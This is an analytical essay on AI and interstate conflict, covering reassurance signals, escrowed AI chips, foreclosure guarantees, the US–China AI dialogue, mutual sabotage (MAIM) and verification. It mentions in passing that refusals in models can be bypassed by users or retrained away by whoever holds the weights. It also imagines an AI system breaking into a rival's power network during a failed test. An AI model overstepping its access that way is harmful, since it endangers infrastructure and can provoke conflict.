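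The best-known precedent is evidence against expecting a preventive attack, since the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and let it end without a war. Unlike the Soviet Union then, China could now retaliate with nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that AGI wouldn't remove that danger, a state with a monopoly on AGI would have even more reason not to attack.

AI may be more likely to lead to war through a crisis than through a planned preventive attack. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China disputes its status. A government could fight over Taiwan partly to hold back a rival's AI, without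 attacking a data centre.

Fearon proposes that states make their nuclear forces harder to destroy, though he warns that the resulting arms race could bring its own dangers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that, regardless of who leads the race, the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. In Powell's terms, such measures reduce the size of the shift in power. If B could hold A's future chance of winning to 0.6 instead of 0.8, A could again offer B enough to prevent an attack.

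## Promising not to use an advantage

In the two-year example, B attacked because it didn't believe A would still offer a fair share once A was stronger. A country that expects to lead in AI may face the same disbelief. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could overcome it with a policy they call restraint. Under this policy, the United States would decide not to "trample" rivals, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy, and would try to convince them that the decision was sincere. It could still compete for trade, allies and military strength.

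### Why it is easier to threaten than to reassure

A state that makes a threat wants its rival to think their aims conflict enough that the threatening state would fight, while a state that offers reassurance wants its rival to think their aims are compatible. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is the harder task. He quotes the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who says that states bargain to try to settle a conflict of interest that both know exists, whereas they use reassurance to try to show that there is no serious conflict to settle.

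A state has reason to reassure a rival only if the rival is unsure of its aims and could harm it out of fear, such as by attacking. States with extreme aims often don't try to reassure rivals, because they would rather take what they want now. The difficult case is a state that has hostile aims and is patient enough to hide them.

A rising state has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whether or not it plans to keep cooperating once it is stronger. In the early 2000s, China largely cooperated with US-led institutions, and American observers couldn't tell whether it accepted them or was avoiding opposition until it grew stronger. Threats, by contrast, become more credible when a state's power is rising. A rising state that is willing to fight now will be more willing later, and one that isn't willing does better to back down and wait than to bluff.

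Reassurance also requires more sacrifice from honest states than threats do. A resolved state can stake its reputation on a threat without expecting to lose it, because it doesn't intend to back down. But a peaceful state that cuts its army to reassure one rival becomes more vulnerable to others. Kydd suggested that leaders could bind themselves by publicly supporting a pacifist ideology. Yoder objects that this would also restrain them against hostile third countries. If honest states will send only weak signals, hostile states can copy them without giving up much.

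Leaders can't rely much on voters to make their assurances credible either. Hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. In some experiments that Yoder cites, leaders faced no audience costs for breaking an assurance.

Rivals may also misread a state's motives. China could want control of the South China Sea for natural resources, national identity, regional military power or control of shipping. The United States would care much more about the last two, so China has reason to stress national identity whatever its real motive. A state making a threat, by contrast, usually wants its priorities known, because it hopes for concessions on the issues it values most. In the 1960s the United States made its commitment to Berlin more believable by admitting that it would back down over Czechoslovakia. A government developing powerful AI is in a position more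 like China's. It can truthfully say that it wants better medicine and faster growth, but the same systems could also help it dominate a rival.

States can build trust by starting with small agreements. Kydd gives the example of two states that sign a trade treaty first and move on to a security treaty if both honour it. This tests a state's honesty only if a dishonest state would rather cheat early than wait. Suppose cheating on the trade treaty is worth 5 and would end all further cooperation. If cheating on the security treaty would be worth only 4, a dishonest state will cheat on the trade treaty and reveal its dishonesty. If cheating on the security treaty would be worth 100, it will honour the trade treaty, just as an honest state would. A series of small agreements on AI would have this weakness if the last step offered a chance of lasting dominance.

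Yoder still considers reassurance possible. A declining state can mildly oppose its rival whatever the rival does, so that the rival gains less by pretending to be friendly. It can also withdraw from a region and see how the rival uses its new freedom. The second method would be hard to apply to AI, because other states can't let the United States dominate the world on a small, harmless scale to see how it behaves.

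### Promises that have to outlast success

Patell and Guest identify two problems that AI makes worse. The "power shift problem" is that a state must be held to its promise after it has become much stronger. A loss that looks heavy today might seem trivial once AI had multiplied the state's economy, and foreign governments that could now punish a broken promise might have no leverage left.

The "type shift problem" is that intentions change. In most signaling models a state's type is fixed, but elections bring in new leaders, and leaders who sincerely promise restraint may change their minds once they have a kind of power that nobody has held before. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the two of them would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Even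 if both men believe that, Beijing learns nothing from it about the next president.

### What an aggressive state would copy

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signaling model to a hard case, in which state A is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage unless state B attacks first. A is either aggressive or restrained, and a restrained A gains nothing from dominating B. A sends a signal, then B attacks or waits. If B waits, A decides whether to dominate it.

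Suppose an aggressive A would gain 100 from dominating B, and B would lose 100. Each side would lose 30 in a preventive war. B will attack if it puts the chance of domination above 30%. Suppose B's estimate is above 30% unless A can reassure it.

A sunk cost can't make A's promise credible. A restrained A would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 130, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate B. An aggressive state will therefore pay any sum that a restrained one would. This reverses Spence's condition, under which the signal must be easier for honest applicants to send. The payment also doesn't change what A does afterward, since domination is still worth 100 more than holding back.

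Installment costs fail for the same reason. A has to bear them whether or not it keeps its promise, so an aggressive A will bear them while it waits for its advantage.

Tying hands can work because A incurs the penalty only if it dominates B. A reputational penalty of 20 would still leave an aggressive A with a gain of 80, so it would break its promise. If the penalty were above 100, even an aggressive A would do better by holding back. A reducible cost must also exceed 100 to have this effect, but A bears it up front and recovers it if it keeps its promise.

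| A's signal | Aggressive A's payoff if it dominates B | Its payoff if it holds back | Does it hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost of 25 | 75 | −25 | No |
| Installment cost of 25 | 75 | −25 | No |
| Reputational penalty of 20 | 80 | 0 | No |
| Reputational penalty of 110 | −10 | 0 | Yes |
| Refundable deposit of 110 | −10 | 0 | Yes |

In the last two rows, both types of A send the signal, so B doesn't learn which type it faces. B can still wait safely because either type would keep the promise. Patell and Guest find that these two signals can reveal A's type only in the unusual case where an aggressive A would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it couldn't use, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up. With these numbers, the penalty would also have to be at least 130.

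In the equations, a deposit has no edge over a reputational penalty of the same size. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval, because somebody else already holds it. American voters may not want to punish a president who breaks a promise to a rival and leaves the United States better off. Foreign governments usually punish one another by refusing to cooperate later, and a dominant state might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some reputational loss would remain, because the United States would give up being admired for its prosperity and have to rule as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough.

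Patell and Guest also calculate how much type shift B can tolerate. If B relies on A being restrained now, it should wait only if the chance of A turning aggressive is no higher than B's loss from war divided by its loss from domination, which is 30% here. They present this as a way for tied hands to fail, but a state that turned aggressive would still keep its promise if the penalty exceeded what it would gain from domination. The limit matters when B is trusting A's intentions, or when A's future leaders might want domination more than anyone allowed for. If the penalty is 110 and B thinks there is a 40% chance that A's next leaders will value domination at 200, B would attack despite the penalty.

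### Putting assets in escrow

An escrow is a refundable deposit held by an independent party. If domination is worth 100 to an aggressive A, the deposit has to be worth more than 100, or more than 80 if A would also suffer a reputational penalty of 20.

Those figures hold only if A can't take the deposit back by force. If A had a 50% chance of recovering it, the expected loss on a deposit of 110 would be only 55, and A would have to hand over more than 200 to be believed. A state strong enough to dominate its rivals might well be able to overpower whoever held its money. Patell and Guest suggest that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it saw A attack. A would then have to strike its rival and the holder at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

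The holder also has to return the deposit eventually. If it does so after ten years, A can wait ten years and then break its promise. Patell and Guest's most practical solution is a deposit that A can benefit from without possessing, such as AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Alternatively, the holder could return the deposit a fixed time after A reached some level of AI capability, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

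Chips lose value as better ones appear, so A would have to keep replacing them. A could also copy its models home before breaking the promise, and would then lose the hardware but keep the models. Even if A kept its promise, the host could threaten to seize the chips in an unrelated dispute.

Economic growth could also make a deposit less effective. If AI made A ten times richer, a deposit that once seemed worth 110 might seem worth only 11. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But it's hard to think of an artefact valuable enough to deter A from breaking its promise if doing so would let it dominate the world.

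The terms would also have to cover a war that B started. In Patell and Guest's model, A loses its deposit in that case too, even though it hasn't broken its promise. Under a real agreement, A would presumably get the money back, because otherwise B could make A lose it by attacking.

A state could instead set up a system that would damage its own assets if it struck first, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could trigger an automatic penalty, just as it could trigger an automatic threat. A rival might also fake the evidence to disable the state's data centres before a war.

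Patell and Guest describe these ideas as speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. A deposit is necessary because a rival fears domination, and the more the rival thinks the United States could gain from dominating it, the more the United States would have to put at risk.

### Giving up the ability to dominate

A state could also try to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". It might build AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even on government orders, such as an order to help design a weapon for overthrowing a foreign government. If rivals were certain the guarantee would hold, they wouldn't need to worry about who ran the country or how rich it became.

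Developers can't yet make such refusals reliable. Users have repeatedly got models to do things that their developers had tried to prevent. A government that held a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, would find this easier than an ordinary user, because anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing.

Rivals would also have to check the guarantee, which would require evidence that the AI systems they knew about had these limits and that the United States was not hiding other powerful systems. The United States would want to protect its technical secrets during any inspection, and ruling out a hidden system might mean tracking much of the computing power in the country.

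Even a guarantee that worked for one AI system might not last, because AI systems help build their successors. A system that refused to help dominate a rival might still help build a successor that wouldn't refuse. Patell and Guest consider making each system refuse to work on any successor that lacks the same guarantee. This would be technically very difficult, and it could stop developers from correcting an AI system whose goals turned out to be wrong. It could also lock in bad or malicious principles.

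Ordinary research poses a similar problem. An AI system might invent a material or a sensor that the armed forces could use against a rival without further help from AI. Blocking all such research would give up many of the system's benefits.

Weapons could also have built-in limits. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which could fire only after an enemy attack. These would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the arsenal. The owner might also fake an attack to unlock them, and the enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A missile that disabled itself over a rival's territory would depend only on its location, which is harder to fake. Chips with built-in limits might also enforce some restrictions on AI systems, though that technology may be years away.

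### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest reply that a real rival would probably be less certain than B is in the hard case, so the United States doesn't have to remove the rival's fear completely.

Suppose B attacks if it puts the chance of domination by A above 30%. It thinks A has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and would be 80% likely to use it. The overall chance is 40%, so B attacks. If A could lower the 80% to 55% by promising not to use the advantage, the overall chance would fall to 27.5% and B would wait. If B expects to catch up, the promise only has to hold until then.

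This makes modest measures more useful than they appear. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of caution about using force. They also suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Private companies write these documents, so the government would have to require such a clause or buy only models that included it.

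Congress could also take more control over the use of force, but the effect would depend on how the law was written. A bill introduced in 2014 defined significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition because it could involve no troops and end within hours. Presidents can also delay telling the intelligence committees about covert operations. Closing these gaps would create a small, informed audience that could object before a president acted, although members of Congress might share the president's wish to dominate the rival.

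Most of these measures require little sacrifice, so even an aggressive government might adopt them to avoid a preventive war. They are more convincing when they constrain future leaders than when they only express good intentions. Patell and Guest don't estimate how much any of them would change a rival's beliefs, so it's hard to say whether a package of them would be enough.

Some measures could also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might convince rivals that such weapons are coming. In the example, suppose the rules cut B's estimate of the chance that A would use an advantage from 80% to 55%, but raised its estimate of the chance that A would gain one from 50% to 70%. B would then put the overall chance of domination at 38.5%, and would still attack.

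Patell and Guest argue that restraint would benefit the United States by avoiding a very damaging war, though critics might call it a concession to America's enemies. They add that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of trying to win a nuclear war. Their argument depends on how likely a preventive attack is. If Burdette and Demelash are right that the chance is low, the cheaper measures may still be worthwhile, but a huge deposit probably isn't.

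### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have started talks that could eventually produce promises of this kind. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). That September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

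The commitments are vague. The two countries are meant to use the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what each side would tell the other.

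On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Bulgarian news report *Доналд Тръмп*, from 24 Chasa, describes Xi calling for more coordination against AI security risks and Trump for more cooperation on AI.

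None of this amounts to a promise not to use a decisive advantage, and neither does the understanding about human control of military AI. The closest thing to such a promise came from the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, after the September visit. The two leaders had agreed to base relations on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, which gives the Chinese government's account in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Wang said fairness included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". That would go further than a promise not to use such an advantage, because it would rule out seeking one. But this was Wang's interpretation of the agreement, and it's hard to reconcile with what American officials have said. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that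 dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

The talks require very little of either government, and either could end them at any time. An aggressive state would join as readily as a restrained one, so taking part reveals little about either side's aims.

The channel could still be useful, because both governments want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American AI system broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test that went wrong. China might treat this as a cyberattack and retaliate unless Washington warned it quickly. A government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so the warning would have to include details that China could check, such as which computers the system had reached and how to shut it out.

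Each side can see whether the other attends meetings and answers messages on the channel. If an incident becomes public, each will also know whether the other had reported it. But when a government reports nothing, the other side can't tell whether nothing went wrong or an accident was hidden. The most informative message would be a warning about an accident that nobody outside had noticed. Sending one would be embarrassing and might reveal a secret capability, so a government that wanted to hide its problems would be unlikely to do it. Over time, such warnings could build trust in each side's accident reports. They would be much weaker evidence of what either side would do with a decisive advantage, because that advantage is worth far more than a reputation for honest reporting.

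Sharing test methods would have similar limits. Chinese officials could learn how American laboratories look for dangerous capabilities without learning what those laboratories had found in their best models. The methods could still help both countries avoid accidents, even if they didn't trust each other.

In the trade truce that the United States and China reached in 2025, Washington agreed to hold off on new technology restrictions in return for a steady supply of critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. American officials later complained that too few rare earths were arriving, and Beijing warned of countermeasures after the November rule on rented computing power. Each government can now argue that the other broke the bargain first, even though shipments and published rules are much easier to observe than the use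 of AI.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. If they agreed on what counts as an incident and how soon each side must report one, each government would at least have made a specific promise that the other might catch it breaking.

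## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that doesn't trust its rival's promises of restraint can threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project before it yields any advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in March 2025, suggested that states could restrain one another this way. It called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

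The argument starts from the fear of falling behind, which can lead a declining state to attack. If one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would rather disable its project than wait. Every government knows that its own project could be disabled too, so none makes a bid for dominance.

Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could be either a prediction or a recommendation. A defender of MAIM replied beneath their article that it is both, because states can already cripple each other's largest AI projects and have reason to do so, and they should keep those projects vulnerable as the technology changes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says such a standoff may arise by default.

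Without safeguards, deterrence through threats of sabotage could be very unstable, because governments might attack suddenly and on poor evidence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists measures to prevent this. States would discuss which projects they would not tolerate and let each other check what they were doing. They would start with mild interference and move up an "escalation ladder" only if the rival continued. They would also avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a bid for dominance. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the plan also involves building data centres in rural areas, so that an attack on one would not kill civilians.

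### Denial instead of punishment

Nuclear retaliation can't undo an attack, but it punishes the attacker by leaving it much worse off than if it had held back. MAIM mainly threatens to make a project fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that denial tends to be more stable than punishment but may be too weak unless it almost guarantees failure.

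Suppose state A's project costs 20 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If state B threatens only to ruin the project, A will go ahead unless sabotage is more than 80% likely to work. If B could threaten a punishment that cost A 1,000, even a 9% chance of punishment would be enough to stop A.

Denial is harder when A fears B. If A thinks giving up would leave it under B's domination, at a loss of 100, then success is worth 200 more to it than failure, and it will now go ahead unless sabotage is more than 90% likely to work. Rehman and his RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, make the related objection that a government loses roughly as much by stopping its project as it would lose to a successful saboteur, so it might as well try.

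Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that won't stop. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods to avoid the worst attacks. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, others would know it had hostile aims.

The last claim conflicts with Spence's condition for a costly signal, because a state that only wants to be left alone also has reason to protect its laboratories once rivals have threatened to sabotage them. Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States become more resilient in order to avoid conflict. Refusing all talks would reveal more about a state's intentions, though even a peaceful government might refuse to negotiate under threat.

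Timing is another difference from nuclear deterrence. A government whose submarines would survive an attack can safely wait, because it can still retaliate afterwards. Tan's formula shows how strongly the prospect of retaliation discourages a first strike. Leaving aside the expense of the attack itself, a state with a 10% chance of disarming its rival, and a loss of 100 if it fails, should strike only if success is worth more than 900. He argues that the loser of an AI race would have no such second strike, so waiting isn't safe. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, concludes that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because peace would depend on both sides being ready to strike first rather than on neither being able to do so without suffering retaliation.

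Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is preemptive and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They don't think MAIM should be judged by its resemblance to MAD, because their case rests on the features of AI and because MAD itself survived even though its assumptions often fit reality imperfectly. That seems a fair reply to anyone who rejects MAIM only because it differs from MAD. But the Iranian precedent isn't very encouraging, since the attackers delayed the programme and then lost track of some of its uranium.

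### Where to draw the line

Deterrence needs a red line that the other side understands. A nuclear missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Hendrycks and Khoja's main candidate for a red line in AI is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves.

MIRI thinks this line comes too late. A recursion might move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. The line is also easy to approach gradually. A company could automate a little more of its research each month without ever taking a step that seemed to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

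A government also can't easily move the line back to the capabilities that make a recursion possible. A model that gets better at ordinary programming probably gets better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Similarly, laws forbid "unreasonable" conduct without listing every example. Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it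 in talks.

Vague threats deter well when ordinary behaviour stays far from the line. The power grid is a favourable example because states don't normally black out each other's cities. AI companies, however, have strong commercial reasons to automate as much research as they can, so they will keep approaching any line drawn on automation, and a rival will have to decide repeatedly whether they have crossed it.

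MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to see, and a government that crossed such a line would still be some way from superintelligence. But states would have to forgo many useful AI systems to prevent a few dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM's inspections could support earlier lines too, so the two sides disagree more about how much AI progress to give up for a wider margin of safety than about the principle.

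### Seeing it crossed

Radar and satellites can detect a missile attack within minutes. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that governments have nothing comparable for AI. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, model designs and uses of data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

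Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts and that many laboratories, some with several sites, may contribute to it. A state may also spread false information to seem further behind than it is. Spying may help, but a spy who can tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also be able to steal the means of building it, and the target can't be sure which the spy came to do.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these problems come from racing to superintelligence and exist whether or not anybody adopts MAIM. They are right that poor information is dangerous in any race, but a policy of sabotage changes how a government responds to a doubtful report. A false alarm that might otherwise have led it to speed up its own research becomes a reason to attack.

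Proponents of deterrence by sabotage expect transparency to provide better evidence of whether a rival has crossed a red line, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand that transparency. MIRI calls this circular because a state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but can obtain them only by threatening to attack if the rival crosses it. The state could instead make refusing inspections the red line, since a refusal is easy to see, but it would then be threatening a rival that might only be protecting its commercial and military secrets.

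### How much evidence to wait for

Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A's project is a breakout, meaning a sudden or secret advance by a state that was supposed to be holding back, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. B has to decide how strong a warning it needs before it attacks. Weak warnings come early, but harmless projects often produce them too. Strong warnings are more reliable, but may come too late to stop A.

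| B attacks after | Harmless projects that B attacks | Breakouts that B attacks in time | Overall chance of a needless attack | Overall chance of responding too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak warning | 40% | 95% | 36% | 0.5% |
| A moderate warning | 10% | 70% | 9% | 3% |
| A strong warning | 1% | 30% | 0.9% | 7% |

No policy removes both the risk of attacking a harmless project and the risk of responding too late. Suppose that B loses 30 whenever it attacks and 100 if it responds too late, and that an attack in time always works. B's expected loss is then 14.2 if it acts on weak warnings, 7.8 if it waits for moderate ones, 8.2 if it waits for strong ones, and 10 if it never attacks. Acting on moderate warnings gives the lowest expected loss, but more than half of B's attacks would then hit harmless projects.

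B's choice depends heavily on how much it fears domination. B should wait for a strong warning if responding too late would mean a loss of only 50, but act on a weak one if the loss would be 1,000. In the second case, about four out of five of its attacks would be mistakes. A government that believed the most alarming accounts of superintelligence could therefore be acting reasonably, given its beliefs, even if the project it attacked was only for cloud computing.

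A faster breakout would have a similar effect. If it took weeks instead of months, each kind of warning would catch fewer breakouts in time, and B would have to act on weaker evidence or stop relying on sabotage. B's ability to rely on sabotage therefore depends heavily on whether Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a breakout would take months or years. Only better evidence, such as from inspections, reduces both missed breakouts and false alarms at the same time.

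The example also assumes that A simply waits for B to decide. Arnold describes how the danger could grow when each side anticipates the other's attack. If A expects B to attack on a weak warning, A may attack first, and B, knowing this, has a reason to attack even sooner.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Nuclear weapons would almost certainly devastate their targets. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would be nearly as certain to work, because a developer can rebuild what it has lost or move its work elsewhere. MIRI expects sabotage to cause delay at most. Its essay reports that in two tabletop exercises on superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. Its author, David Abecassis, had not yet seen even unrestricted attacks halt AI development in a game. He admits that this is a small sample,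 and the results of such games depend on their designers' assumptions.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, conspicuous buildings, that security at most laboratories is poor, and that their supply chains are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take a lot of time and effort and make it harder for a company to compete. This is a strong argument that sabotage could hurt a project badly today, but a weaker one that it could produce the 80% or 90% chance of failure that A would need to expect in the earlier example. MIRI warns that if it can't, B would have to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. B would then be relying on punishment, with a much greater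 risk of war.

Even if a rival's AI project is vulnerable to sabotage now, it may not remain so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that algorithms and chips will keep improving even if the largest data centres are attacked. Eventually a developer could surpass today's most advanced AI without such a data centre, or could spread the work over many small ones. Sabotage could therefore slow AI down but probably not stop it permanently. Stronger security might also make covert interference impractical, leaving overt military attack as the only threat, which they consider dangerously unstable.

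Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that this time could be valuable, since researchers could use it to make AI systems safer and governments could use it to prepare. But they think MAIM could also backfire, because states locked in mutual sabotage would want AI systems that are good at gaining power over an adversary, and such systems might be harder for anyone to control. They can't say which effect would be larger, or whether MAIM carries more risk of nuclear escalation than an open race.

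### Whether a government would dare

A government that has already suffered a nuclear attack may have little left to lose by retaliating, whereas a saboteur acts in peacetime, before the project has harmed anyone, and risks retaliation from its rival. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American warning to show that vague red lines can deter. If the warning does deter cyberattacks, it also helps protect American AI projects from sabotage.

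Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue that it doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, because a project that may fail is less attractive whoever sabotages it. Anonymity makes the threat easier to carry out, since it lowers the risk of retaliation. But it fits badly with the escalation ladder, whose lower steps are supposed to communicate the threatening state's growing alarm. The state running the project can't heed a warning if it doesn't know who sent it, or if it mistakes the sabotage for an ordinary fault.

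Another obstacle is that governments regard training AI as normal and an attack on a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and suggest that states may come to see a bid for total dominance as an act of war. They point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it, and that a government that doesn't could start a war by continuing to develop AI as usual.

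There is little sign of such a change so far. MIRI asked in 2025 why, apart from export controls, nobody seemed to be threatening or sabotaging AI projects to stop AI progress. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. The United States hasn't said clearly how it would respond to sabotage of its own projects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes filling this gap with sanctions and diplomatic penalties, set out in a detailed and largely classified policy and a shorter, vaguer public statement. This would increase the penalties for sabotaging American projects, whereas MAIM requires both countries to accept that their projects are vulnerable to sabotage.

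### Sparing a rival that complies

MIRI's checklist of seven conditions for deterrence does not include assurance, but A has no reason to hold back if B will sabotage it anyway. In the warning example, if B acts on weak warnings, it has a 40% chance of attacking a harmless project and a 95% chance of attacking a breakout. Only the difference of 55 percentage points gives A a reason to comply. If B waits for a moderate warning, the difference is 60 points, so B would deter A slightly better while making a quarter as many needless attacks.

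Nuclear deterrence fairly easily assures states that they will be spared if they comply, since a state that launches nothing can usually expect no retaliation. With AI, a state that stopped just short of what its rival forbids would still look threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja say that military cyber units prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. If those units also carried out small attacks on permitted projects, as the teams in the tabletop exercises did to each other, the threatened state would suffer sabotage whether or not it complied, which would weaken the assurance further.

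Mazarr proposes that the United States and China drop the threat of sabotage and formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while making their own AI industries and societies much harder to disrupt. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would give either side total dominance.

The pledge would not be credible on its own, since a government that planned an attack would also sign it, and Mazarr concedes that mutual trust is too low for promises alone to solve the problem. Resilience would do more to prevent attacks, because states are less tempted to launch an attack that would achieve little. But resilience also protects dangerous projects. This matters little if Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, because rivals will have time to adapt. But if a few months of automated research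 could put one state far ahead, the defences he recommends would protect the project its rivals most needed to stop.

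## Verification: checking an agreement without giving away secrets

A promise to leave a rival's AI projects alone, or to pause one's own, is easier to believe if the rival would probably notice a breach. Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. It has to make detection likely enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, but it doesn't have to catch every breach.

### How much detection is enough

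Suppose that complying with an agreement is worth 0 to a state, cheating without being caught is worth a gain, and being caught costs a penalty. The state does better by complying if:

chance of detection ≥ gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

With a gain of 4 and a penalty of 6, a 40% chance of detection is enough. If new technology raises the gain to 12 and the penalty stays at 6, the required chance rises to 67%. Bringing it back down to 40% would take a penalty of 18.

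The formula assumes that a state caught cheating loses its gain, which may not happen if others catch it late. If it kept the gain, deterring the first state would take a 67% chance of detection instead of 40%. Even certain detection would not deter the second, because its gain would exceed the penalty by 6. An agreement therefore needs a long enough response window, which is the time between a rival's breakout and the point at which it is too late to act.

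Somebody also has to impose the penalty. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. A government may also keep quiet to protect the spy or sensor that found the violation, which is a version of the disclosure dilemma that states face in a crisis. If only half of detected violations led to any response, deterring a state that stood to gain 4 from cheating would require an 80% chance of detection, and a gain of 12 would be too tempting even if detection were certain.

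### Why inspections can make an agreement impossible

Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why states often refuse to admit more inspectors. An inspector who looks closely enough to rule out cheating may also learn where the host's weapons are, how good they are and how to attack them.

Suppose the agreement is worth 5 to the inspecting state, and the two sides can choose among three levels of inspection.

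| Type of checking | Chance of detecting cheating | What the inspecting state could gain by using what it learns to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 30% | 1 |
| Visits to declared sites | 55% | 3 |
| Visits anywhere, without notice | 90% | 8 |

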